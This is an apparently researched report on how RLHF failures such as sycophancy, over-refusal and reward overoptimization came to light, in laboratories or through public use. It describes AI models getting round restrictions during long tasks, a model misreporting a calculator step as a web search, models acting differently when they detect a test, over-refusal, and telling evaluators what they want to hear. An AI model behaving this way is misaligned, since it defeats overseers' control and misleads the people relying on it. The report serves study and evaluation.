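# Which failures of RLHF were found in laboratories and which through public use

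## How RLHF works and what counts as discovering a failure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write answers that people rate highly. People compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to write answers that the second network scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this sequence as the standard framework for fitting large language models to human preferences.

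Critics and developers have blamed seven failures on RLHF. Models state falsehoods fluently (hallucination). Training keeps raising the predicted rating after the answers stop improving (overoptimization). A model's confidence stops matching how often it is right (calibration loss), its outputs lose variety (mode collapse), and it flatters the user or agrees too readily (sycophancy). It refuses harmless requests (over-refusal), while some prompts still draw out answers it learned to refuse (jailbreaks). People disagree about how these failures came to light. Some say that only public products exposed them, others that laboratories already knew about them, and others that outside researchers with access to the models could have found them without a mass launch. The dispute bears on how much a developer can learn before release.

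### From base model to tuned model

Training begins with a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. Given a prompt x, a base model assigns a probability to every possible continuation y. Its training objective does not include helpfulness, honesty or obedience. A base model may follow a question with three more questions, because web pages often do.

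In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a set of prompts and the developer trains the model to imitate them, with no reward signal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, its first broad application of RLHF to instructions. This stage used about 13,000 prompts and a team of about 40 contractors. Written answers are expensive, though, and for qualities such as tone or tact there is no single correct answer. People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

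The developer collects comparisons between answers. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which y

ields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so two trained contractors chose differently on more than a quarter of pairs. Every later step in the process nevertheless uses their choices as the standard of quality.

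A reward model turns the comparisons into a score. It is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. Suppose a person preferred answer a to answer b. The loss on that pair, the quantity that training drives down, is

loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts a gap in scores into a probability. With a gap of zero, the reward model predicts an even chance that a person prefers a; with a gap of 1 it predicts 73%, and with a gap of 2, 88%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates who will win. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, because only the differences between scores matter. A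 reward model's score therefore has no absolute meaning, and developers fix the zero point by convention.

Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), limits how far each update can move the model. If the developer maximized the score alone, the model would drift toward whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. The developer therefore subtracts a charge for drifting. In the form that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave it, the reward becomes

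R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ).

Here ρ is the starting model, π is the model in training, and β sets the size of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as likely as at the start, the penalty for that answer is β times log 10, or about 2.3β. The average log ratio over the answers π produces is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which gives the KL penalty its name. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for including the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

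This objective has an exact ideal solution:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

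Lowering β makes the tuned model favor higher-scoring answers more strongly, even when the scores stay the same. Suppose the starting model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a showy one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the showy answer one point higher. The ideal tuned model gives the showy answer 23% of the time with β at 1, 86% with β at 0.25, and over 99.9% with β at 0.1. As β goes to zero, all the probability moves to the top-scoring answer, and Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly.

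The formula also suggests several possible causes when a tuned model misbehaves. The fault may already be in ρ, from the base model or the written examples. It may lie in the comparisons, if people reward the wrong thing, or in the reward model, if it learned the comparisons badly. Or a low β may have amplified a slight preference into a rule. Incomplete training may also be to blame, since real training runs only approximate the ideal. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their trained models and the computed optimum after two million training samples, though longer training largely closed it.

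A developer can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change, and each reply takes n times as much computation to generate. Researchers like the method because they can calculate how much optimization it applies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses both best-of-n and reinforcement learning to chart how quality first rises and then falls under optimization. It gives the KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting model as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence for a comparable gain, so the same divergence does not represent the same amount of optimization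 in both methods.

Developers have since added variants. Direct preference optimization fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model, and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards replaces the human-trained score with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) explains that the underlying objective for verifiable rewards is the one above with a different source for r. Faults that follow from the form of the objective can therefore occur without any human ratings.

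### The systems, 2017 to 2022

Most of the disputed dates fall within five and a half years, and most of the early systems came from one company.

- June 2017. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained agents in Atari games and simulated robots from people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. They also reported that collecting choices throughout training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.
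- September 2019. Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to text with GPT-2, a model of 774 million parameters. Some 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of a story's continuation. They used 60,000 for summaries.
- June 2020. OpenAI (2020) opened a private beta of its API, an interface through which other people's software can send prompts to a model. It ran models from the GPT-3 family, without RLHF.
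- September 2020. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had only supervised fine-tuning.
- January 2022. InstructGPT models became the API's default, as announced in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). An early version had been on the API since January 2021. The paper by Ouyang and colleagues followed in March 2022.
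- 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT, which it had trained with the InstructGPT method on conversations as well as single instructions. Anyone with an OpenAI account could use it free of charge, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

### Why one date is not enough

Ask when somebody discovered a failure and the answer depends on what "discovered" means. Five steps need separate dates.

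- Predicted: someone argued in writing that the failure would occur, before anyone had reported it.
- Observed: someone recorded at least one case in a real model.
- Measured: someone counted cases, or compared models, by a stated procedure.
- Explained: someone gave a cause and supported it with an experiment or a derivation.
- Acted on: a developer changed the training, the product or the release because of the failure.

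The steps need not come in this order, and some failures skip one. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have predicted that the summarizing models Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019 would learn to copy. The models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, and paid raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. In the same paper, the researchers suggested that this happened because they had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and a rater in a hurry can check a copied sentence at a glance. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues responded by collecting comparisons in large batches, training the raters, answering their questions in a shared chat room and tracking agreement, which reached 77% between raters and researchers. Researchers had observed and measured the failure,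 found a plausible explanation and developed a remedy in the laboratory within about twelve months, with no product involved.

Wordiness took a different course. Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether their reward model could recognize an improved summary when the improvement made it shorter. It gave the improved version the higher score 62.6% of the time, while human judges picked that version 76.4% of the time. So a bias toward length was on record, with a number attached, in September 2020. When ChatGPT appeared 26 months later, OpenAI listed among its known limitations that the model was "often excessively verbose", blamed trainers who preferred longer answers, and cited the 2020 paper on "well-known over-optimization issues". Someone who dates discovery by measurement will credit a laboratory in 2020. Someone who dates it by an effective remedy in a product has to look later than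 the launch. Both can cite documents, and they are not really disagreeing about the facts. (Nor had the researchers ignored length in 2020. They restricted their data to summaries of similar size and corrected their results for it, which protected the experiment and left the next product as wordy as ever.)

Discoveries also need to be classified carefully by who made them. A developer's experiment is a planned test on a model in the laboratory, often with no outside person involved. For example, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human rater with a program that scored how positive a text sounded, to compare the trained model with the known optimum. A developer's trial puts the model in front of staff, contractors or a small pilot group. Outside access means that researchers and hobbyists query the model through an API, or download its weights and run it themselves. Mass use means that the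 general public uses a product for its own purposes.

Trials tend to find the failures their organizers thought to ask about. InstructGPT's contractors filled in a form for each answer, with boxes for invented facts, violent content, harmful advice and several other faults, but none for flattery or needless refusal. A contractor could give a flattering answer or a needless refusal a lower overall quality rating, but nobody could later count how many answers were marked down for either reason.

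InstructGPT also shows that public use and laboratory testing can both contribute to finding a failure. Most of its prompts came from API customers trying earlier versions in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with the models, and contractors judged the answers in OpenAI's own trial. A failure found this way should be credited to both the trial and the customers, who supplied the variety of prompts.

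### Rules of evidence

This report dates the discovery of a failure by the earliest public record of it, whoever made that record. A dated forum post therefore takes precedence over a conference paper published six months later. A developer's recollection that staff already knew about the failure changes the date only if a document from the time supports it.

An anecdote counts as an observation of a failure, not a measurement of how often it happens. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI printed two models' replies to a request about Christopher Columbus arriving in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT went along with the false premise, and ChatGPT corrected it. The example shows that InstructGPT could fail in this way, but it gives no failure rate for either model. A thousand screenshots from users wouldn't give one either, because people post the striking cases and nobody counts the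 ordinary ones.

A failure in a model trained without RLHF is evidence about RLHF only as a baseline for comparison. Users spent months attributing the habits of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to RLHF before *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected the record. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that the model was trained by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and highly rated samples. Applying this standard strictly rules out much of what outsiders saw on OpenAI's API before late 2022.

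Even with these rules, comparing publication dates tends to favor the public, because developers choose what to publish and when. Gao and colleagues found that large reward models needed about as many comparisons as small ones, roughly 2,000, before they did much better than chance. They added in a footnote that this contradicted "some other internal findings", but gave no details. InstructGPT had been on the API for a year before OpenAI published its account of the method and its limits. A laboratory's staff knew of a failure by the date they published it, but may have known long before. Users have less reason to wait, and many post a strange reply on the day they get it. A laboratory that appears to trail users by a few weeks may therefore have been ahead.

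The API raises a different difficulty because it was both a research tool and a business. OpenAI presented it in June 2020 as a source of revenue and a way to learn what goes wrong when people use such models. The private beta included companies such as Reddit and Quizlet and researchers at the Middlebury Institute, and a separate academic program began with very few places. By September, OpenAI (2020) was calling the API its first commercial product and had received tens of thousands of applications. A fault that a hobbyist found through the API can be cited as evidence for outside access, since no mass launch was needed, or for deployment, since the hobbyist was using something OpenAI had built to sell. The academic program comes closest to access without a product, but its few researchers were still sending prompts to a commercial service.

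## The view that deployment taught what research could not

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* is the clearest early statement of this view. Eight of the company's staff, led by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, wrote it in March 2022, after nearly two years of running the API. They said that releasing powerful models had taught them "far more than would have been possible through research alone" about how to keep such models safe and how people misuse them.

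### What GPT-3's customers taught OpenAI

When OpenAI's staff prepared for misuse, they paid particular attention to influence operations (organized campaigns to mislead the public). They wrote their first rules with misleading political text in mind and, for the code-writing model Codex, malware. They then caught hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including writing spam to promote dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. Neither of these had featured as prominently as influence operations in the company's first risk assessments. Some misuse came as a complete surprise, and some was of a kind "which we anticipated but didn't expect to be so prevalent", though the essay doesn't specify which examples were which.

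OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. The reasoning was plausible, but customers' behavior contradicted it. In a later pilot study of longer text, OpenAI found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke its rules. Staff came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. They published no figures, so nobody outside the company can check how small the effect was.

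Academic benchmarks (standard test sets for comparing models) had not prepared OpenAI for this. Many used multiple-choice questions, although the risk was in what a model would write. Some measured one narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped every kind of offense as "toxicity". Their prompts were unlike customers' prompts, and they left out types of output that OpenAI had found accompanied misuse, such as erotic content. The company built its own measures and classifiers and used them to filter the training data for later models.

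### From lesson to doctrine

OpenAI turned this experience into a general policy called iterative deployment, which meant releasing a system early, watching how people used it, and applying the lessons to the next one. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for the policy in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that is generally smarter than humans. Altman argued that releasing weaker versions first leaves fewer situations in which society has "one shot to get it right". He added that it was hard to plan without experience because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far.

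Altman has repeated the argument often. He wrote in *Reflections* (2025) that ChatGPT began this way. Staff had noticed that developers enjoyed talking to the model in the API's playground, and thought a demo would help OpenAI make its models "better and safer". In a Stanford talk transcribed in STVP's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), he said that more capable models would need "an even tighter feedback loop" on how people use them. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he called the policy "one of our best decisions ever" and recalled that it had been controversial. Some of the doubt about selling AI at all came from inside the company. The OpenAI researcher Achiam (2023) recalled being a firm "No" on commercialization in 2019, out of concern for what the incentives would do to the company.

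These essays are weak evidence about RLHF, because Altman's company earns its money by releasing models and neither *Reflections* nor *Ten years* names a fault that public use exposed.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives the fullest statement of this view. OpenAI had previously expected AGI to arrive in one sudden leap, in which case experience with today's products would teach developers little about the system that matters, and they could only practice being careful. By 2025 it saw AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, where the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. In that case, OpenAI wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

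Iterative deployment depends on each system resembling the one before. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, questioned that premise in an interview for *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He said the approach works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's systems might differ a lot from their predecessors. The AI commentator Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepts iterative deployment for now, given proper precautions, but expects abrupt changes at which existing safety methods stop working. On this account, a developer should use deployment partly to find out when to stop, and can be bolder with a model it can switch off than with one whose weights anyone can download.

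OpenAI also limits the doctrine of learning from release. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities until the company has sufficiently minimized the risks. Learning from release is therefore meant for faults that a company can tolerate in public use, such as wordiness and needless refusals.

### Why use might teach more than testing

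People who hold this view have to explain why a careful laboratory couldn't learn the same things. Part of the explanation is that test prompts differ from real ones. OpenAI measured this difference in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) by having GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from a test or from real use. The model mistook real conversations for tests 5.4% of the time, but it almost always recognized conversations from conventional test sets, which consist mostly of invented examples, as tests. A model that can tell the two apart may also behave better when it detects a test.

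The same project compared ordinary conversations with difficult prompts as ways to predict how a model would behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations that users had held with an older model, removed its last reply and had a newer model write one instead. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations. In 13 comparisons, the rate of some kind of misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7, about what chance would give. The difficult prompts also came from real users, but OpenAI had chosen them because they had made earlier models misbehave, and that selection seems to have made them a poor guide to ordinary use.

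Replay also has weaknesses. Its predictions for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. It predicted 1.7 cases of one kind of misbehavior per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

OpenAI's project of replaying past conversations counts against the view that each new model's faults show only after the public uses it. GPT-5.1 reached users with a new fault. It used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a web search. According to Williams and colleagues, an audit of replayed conversations would have found the fault before release. The audit needed many real conversations, which came from an earlier product, but it didn't need anyone to use GPT-5.1.

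Users also have motives that testers lack. A spammer who makes money from advertising a fake cure will keep rewording the request until something works, while a contractor rating answers has no such incentive. Developers can hire people to imitate spammers, but only after somebody has thought of spam as a possible use. OpenAI's 2022 examples are good evidence for this part of the argument.

There is less evidence for the claim that effects on people build up over time. The claim is plausible, since one flattering reply does little harm and a test that grades replies one at a time cannot detect the effect of a month of flattery. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for excessive flattery is an obvious candidate for this kind of harm. But collecting usage data does not by itself measure how people are affected. In 2022 OpenAI admitted that its internal studies of social impact had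 "often raised more questions than answers", and the replay method of 2026 regenerates only one reply per conversation. Its designers saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates when they simulated several turns, but they were estimating how often the model misbehaves, not what happens to the user afterwards.

### The long-running model of 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a recent case. OpenAI had trained a model to work by itself for very long periods and let some of its staff use it under monitoring. The model had been through the company's existing tests, but these were not built for such long tasks and missed unwanted behavior that appeared in use. Earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. Each step in a series could look acceptable even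 when the series led to a result that nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access. Its staff wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of single actions. They then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the staff judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI restored limited access and concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

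This is good evidence that real work exposes faults that prepared tests miss, but poor evidence for learning from the public, because there was no public release and the users were employees in a developer's trial. One of the incidents OpenAI describes occurred during an internal evaluation, so it counts as a laboratory finding. OpenAI attributes the failures to the model's persistence on long tasks and does not connect them with human ratings.

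In the 2022 essay, "deployment" meant use by outside developers and their customers. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release. The company had also begun to ask for more safety work before any deployment. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, which implies that some lessons must come before use.

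### Misuse of GPT-3 and faults of RLHF

The 2022 examples have a different weakness as evidence about RLHF. They concern GPT-3, which in its original form was a base model. Nobody had trained it to refuse anything, so a user who asked for a racist role-play had not found a jailbreak, and a spammer who got usable spam had found a model doing what it was built to do. The fault lay in the user's purpose and in the lack of safeguards. When InstructGPT comes up in the essay, the news is good: developers "overwhelmingly prefer" it to the base models. None of the seven failures blamed on RLHF is among the lessons that OpenAI credited to deployment. (The essay came out eight months before ChatGPT, so it could hardly have drawn on that launch.)

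Not all of the lessons required many users. OpenAI's finding about length caps came from a pilot of longer output with a small number of customers.

Someone who holds the view can accept all of this and still make a more modest claim, that deployment shows which of the known faults matter. Researchers can list many ways a model can go wrong, and a developer can't fix them all before release. The remark about misuse that OpenAI had anticipated, but not in such quantity, fits this claim better than the bolder one. So does a passage by Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. Clark writes, as quoted by the software developer Willison, that people who foresee harms tend to misjudge their timing, scale and severity. ChatGPT's wordiness is an example from RLHF itself, since OpenAI could have foreseen it from its own 2020 measurements.

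The modest claim is largely right about frequency, because a laboratory without customers or records of their requests cannot count how often they will ask for something. It is less convincing about importance. A developer counts the faults that its classifiers are designed to detect, and a rare fault may be much more serious than a common one. OpenAI does not expect its replay method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The modest claim therefore establishes that public use helps to measure failures and gives developers a reason to act on them, though somebody may have predicted or observed the same failures long before.

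### Brundage's objection

In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI also wrote that it had held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it then expected AGI to come as a sudden leap, and so treated current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Brundage, who had taken part in the discussions about GPT-2 but had since left the company, publicly objected to this account. In posts that Nolan quotes, he wrote that the release "foreshadowed OpenAI's current philosophy of iterative deployment", because the company released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He added that none of the caution rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

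Documents from 2019 support him on the procedure. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, from that November, presents the largest model as the last step of a staged release and lists what the company had learned over nine months. Readers surveyed by Cornell researchers gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead. It had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Kreps and McCain, who had worked with OpenAI on that research, likewise wrote in *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* that the company delayed the full model to monitor its use. OpenAI did hope that the exercise would help "developers of future powerful models", which sounds a little like practice for AGI, but people can prepare for stronger systems without expecting them to arrive suddenly.

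It is unclear whether the delay achieved much. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that by August 2019 the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release was not particularly useful for work so easy to copy, though it might set a precedent.

Brundage worried more about the future than about the historical record. He read the 2025 statement as setting a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to act on a concern and should otherwise keep shipping. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, went further and called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". The GPT-2 episode is an odd precedent for either side to claim, because OpenAI had no commercial product at the time and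 much of what it learned came from researchers. Besides the Cornell survey, a team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and OpenAI's staff built a detector for its text.

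## The view that laboratories had already found the failures

OpenAI listed five limitations in the post that announced ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The public had not yet used the product, so the company must have learned of them in some other way. People who credit the laboratories can trace most of the five to an earlier document, usually one of OpenAI's own.

### The launch-day list

OpenAI listed hallucination first, writing that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning has no source of truth to check answers against. Training a model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it can answer correctly. Supervised fine-tuning misleads the model because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but the example reflects what its human writer knows.

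In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had already measured how often InstructGPT invented facts. That August, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) explained that RLHF depends on people judging a model's work accurately, and that on tasks where they can't, models "might learn to tell our human evaluators what they want to hear".

The point about written examples is older. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a forum post that was online by December 2021, works it out in detail. Behavior cloning is the general name for imitation training such as supervised fine-tuning. Let x be the prompt, y the answer, and z something that the human writer knows and the model doesn't. A model that imitates the writer as well as it can learns

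p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|x, z).

Sampling an answer from this distribution is equivalent to guessing a value of z and then answering as if the guess were fact. The output doesn't show that the model guessed. According to the post, this was already a serious problem with GPT-2 and GPT-3. Reinforcement learning should help, since a model with misplaced confidence gets less reward, but the usual KL penalty discourages correcting the model's confidence as much as it discourages any other change.

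OpenAI's remark about caution describes over-refusal, although OpenAI lists it under hallucination. The nearest precedent is a test in the InstructGPT paper, where researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" when unsure of an answer. The RLHF models then tended to give truthful but uninformative replies instead of confident falsehoods. Ouyang and colleagues reasonably counted this as an improvement on GPT-3, but a model with that tendency may also decline questions it could have answered. Both passages concern factual questions, not harmless requests that sound dangerous.

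The second limitation was sensitivity to phrasing. ChatGPT could claim not to know an answer and then give it correctly after a slight rewording. Researchers already knew that base models were sensitive to wording. Two InstructGPT researchers had each spent an hour looking for the opening text that best got GPT-3 to follow instructions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when the best opening text was added to GPT-3's prompt. This is the weakest of the five precedents, because a large effect of wording on GPT-3 is little evidence about a tuned model that wrongly claims ignorance, and the InstructGPT paper doesn't include that fault among the mistakes it describes.

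OpenAI itself cited the 2020 summarization work and the 2022 study of overoptimization as precedents for ChatGPT's verbosity. It also said that ChatGPT overused certain phrases, such as the reminder that it was a language model trained by OpenAI.

The fourth limitation was that ChatGPT usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant when it should have asked. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* had predicted this too, since a model that copies a well-informed person will ask questions as rarely as that person does. InstructGPT's training probably made this worse. Its contractors had instructions to infer what the user wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. In the reinforcement learning stage, each episode ended after a single reply, so a clarifying question could never be rewarded for the better answer it led to. ChatGPT's trainers worked with whole conversations, but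 they still ranked alternative versions of a single message.

Finally, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias. Ouyang and colleagues had already reported that InstructGPT in most cases did what the user asked even if that could cause harm, and they called this "perhaps the greatest limitation" of the model. When asked to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3. Jan Leike, one of the project's two team leads, had told Fortune (2022) in January that the model could still produce toxic remarks, violent prose and false information, and that it was open to abuse because it followed instructions.

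Nearly two months after the launch, Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) still quoted OpenAI's list to explain the product's faults. A critical essay in Communications of the ACM held that ChatGPT "made all the same kinds of mistakes that its predecessors did". This only partly supports the view that laboratories had already found the failures, because outsiders had been using those predecessors through the API since 2020 and could have found the mistakes there.

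### What the InstructGPT researchers had noticed

The InstructGPT paper describes several faults missing from the launch list. The model replied to a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating by saying that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it said that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed the cannonball's size, weight and density among the unknowns.

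Ouyang and colleagues offered a likely cause for each fault. Few training prompts contained a false premise, so the model was rarely trained to reject one. The hedging probably came from their instructions, which told contractors to reward humility about what one can know. The contractors may therefore have favored answers that hedged, and the reward model learned to do the same. The researchers thought they could greatly reduce both faults by paying people to look for bad answers and adding those to the training data. They cited no earlier report of either fault.

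They also found that the model did worse when an instruction contained several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, and that it often replied in English to instructions in other languages. They cited six publications from 2020 and 2021 on invented facts, toxic text and ignored instructions in language models in general. These faults were documented before anyone had applied RLHF to a broad range of instructions.

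Researchers found in the laboratory that RLHF also lowered the model's scores on public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and they tested fixes there. A larger KL penalty reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on two of the tests. Mixing some ordinary text prediction back into the training worked better but did not fully solve the problem.

The best evidence that laboratories act on what they know is OpenAI's response to models accepting false premises. Its staff recorded the fault in March 2022, and in November the company advertised ChatGPT's ability to challenge incorrect premises, using the Columbus question as its example. There was no mass launch between the finding and the attempt to fix it.

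### Faults missing from both lists

Neither the launch list nor the InstructGPT researchers' account of their model's mistakes and limitations mentions flattery, emotional reliance on the model, or a general loss of variety. These omissions are serious. Flattery led to the 2025 rollback, which Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, attributed to "an AI personality bug".

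OpenAI had come close to identifying some of them. In August 2022 it predicted sycophancy when it warned that models might tell evaluators what they want to hear, but its concern was tasks too hard for people to check, such as finding every flaw in a large body of code, rather than users who enjoy agreement. On emotional reliance, Ouyang and colleagues remarked that a customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, though those people may not want that. Their appendix includes an illustrative API prompt in which someone tells an AI assistant that they are feeling down. So OpenAI knew that people told the model about their moods, but its contractors' form had no question about how the replies might affect users.

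The loss of variety counts against the view that laboratories had already found the failures. OpenAI reported in August 2022 that some customers found InstructGPT's answers significantly less creative than those of the base models, "something we hadn't realized" from running the model on public benchmarks. Paying customers noticed this before ChatGPT was released, so finding it did not require a mass launch, but the laboratory's tests had missed it.

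OpenAI also did not treat its launch list as complete. It asked users to report problems "that we are not already aware of", offered up to $500 in API credits through a contest, and said it was particularly interested in harmful answers that arose in ordinary use.

### Learning from weak models

A stronger version of the view holds that building and studying weak models was the right way to learn how RLHF fails. Paul Christiano, who led much of OpenAI's early work on RLHF and left at the start of 2021, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He wrote that researchers could make reasonable arguments about how RLHF would eventually fail, "but you can learn more by building the system and studying it". Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took no interest in its deeper problems.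 It is also hard to persuade anyone to work on a speculative flaw in a method that nobody has built.

Christiano wanted researchers to create failures deliberately, which can be done without a product. For example, they could train a model under a weak overseer and watch whether it behaves well until it can overpower that overseer. He thought such a demonstration would convince most researchers that a stronger model might do the same to a stronger overseer.

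Critics raised several objections in the comments. One was that RLHF was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI and set Google and Microsoft racing each other. Christiano replied that RLHF had improved the models only modestly over supervised fine-tuning, and that free access and the chat format mattered more. He accepted the $10 billion figure once it was clear that the critic was comparing it with total investment of $200 to $500 billion.

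Another critic compared deliberately producing failures to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Christiano answered that a weak model overpowering a weak overseer poses no such danger. For riskier experiments, he favored weighing risks against benefits, with outside oversight because people tend to underestimate the risks of their own work.

The objection most relevant to discovery is that lessons from weak models may not carry over to strong ones. A commenter argued that a fix for a weak system is unlikely to work on a strong one whose abilities come from a different source. OpenAI had conceded something similar in August 2022, when it wrote that most of its lessons from InstructGPT might not be directly useful if there were a major discontinuity in AI progress. *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*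 goes further and calls it "completely wrong" to infer from RLHF's success that alignment is tractable.

These critics are mostly concerned with future systems that could deceive or overpower the people training them. Laboratory findings about everyday faults carried over rather well to public systems. The preference for long answers that OpenAI measured in a summarizing model in 2020 appeared again in ChatGPT, despite a different task and different raters.

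Christiano weakens his case more by conceding that most of the methods meant to build on RLHF worked poorly with GPT-3 and only began to work with later models, so researchers could have waited. He had expected techniques such as debate, in which models argue in front of a human judge, to become interesting with a small version of GPT-3, and was off by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers can find a behavior in the laboratory only with models large enough to show it, and they may badly misjudge how large that is.

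### Frequency, harm and the customers' prompts

OpenAI's list of limitations recorded faults it had observed, but OpenAI knew little about how often users would meet them or how much harm they would do. Ouyang and colleagues found the sock and pumpkin errors while trying out their model, and illustrated them with hand-picked prompts. Their contractors did check answers for violent content, harmful advice and similar faults, but most of these were too rare to show a statistically significant difference between models. The researchers had also asked contractors to judge whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the answer.

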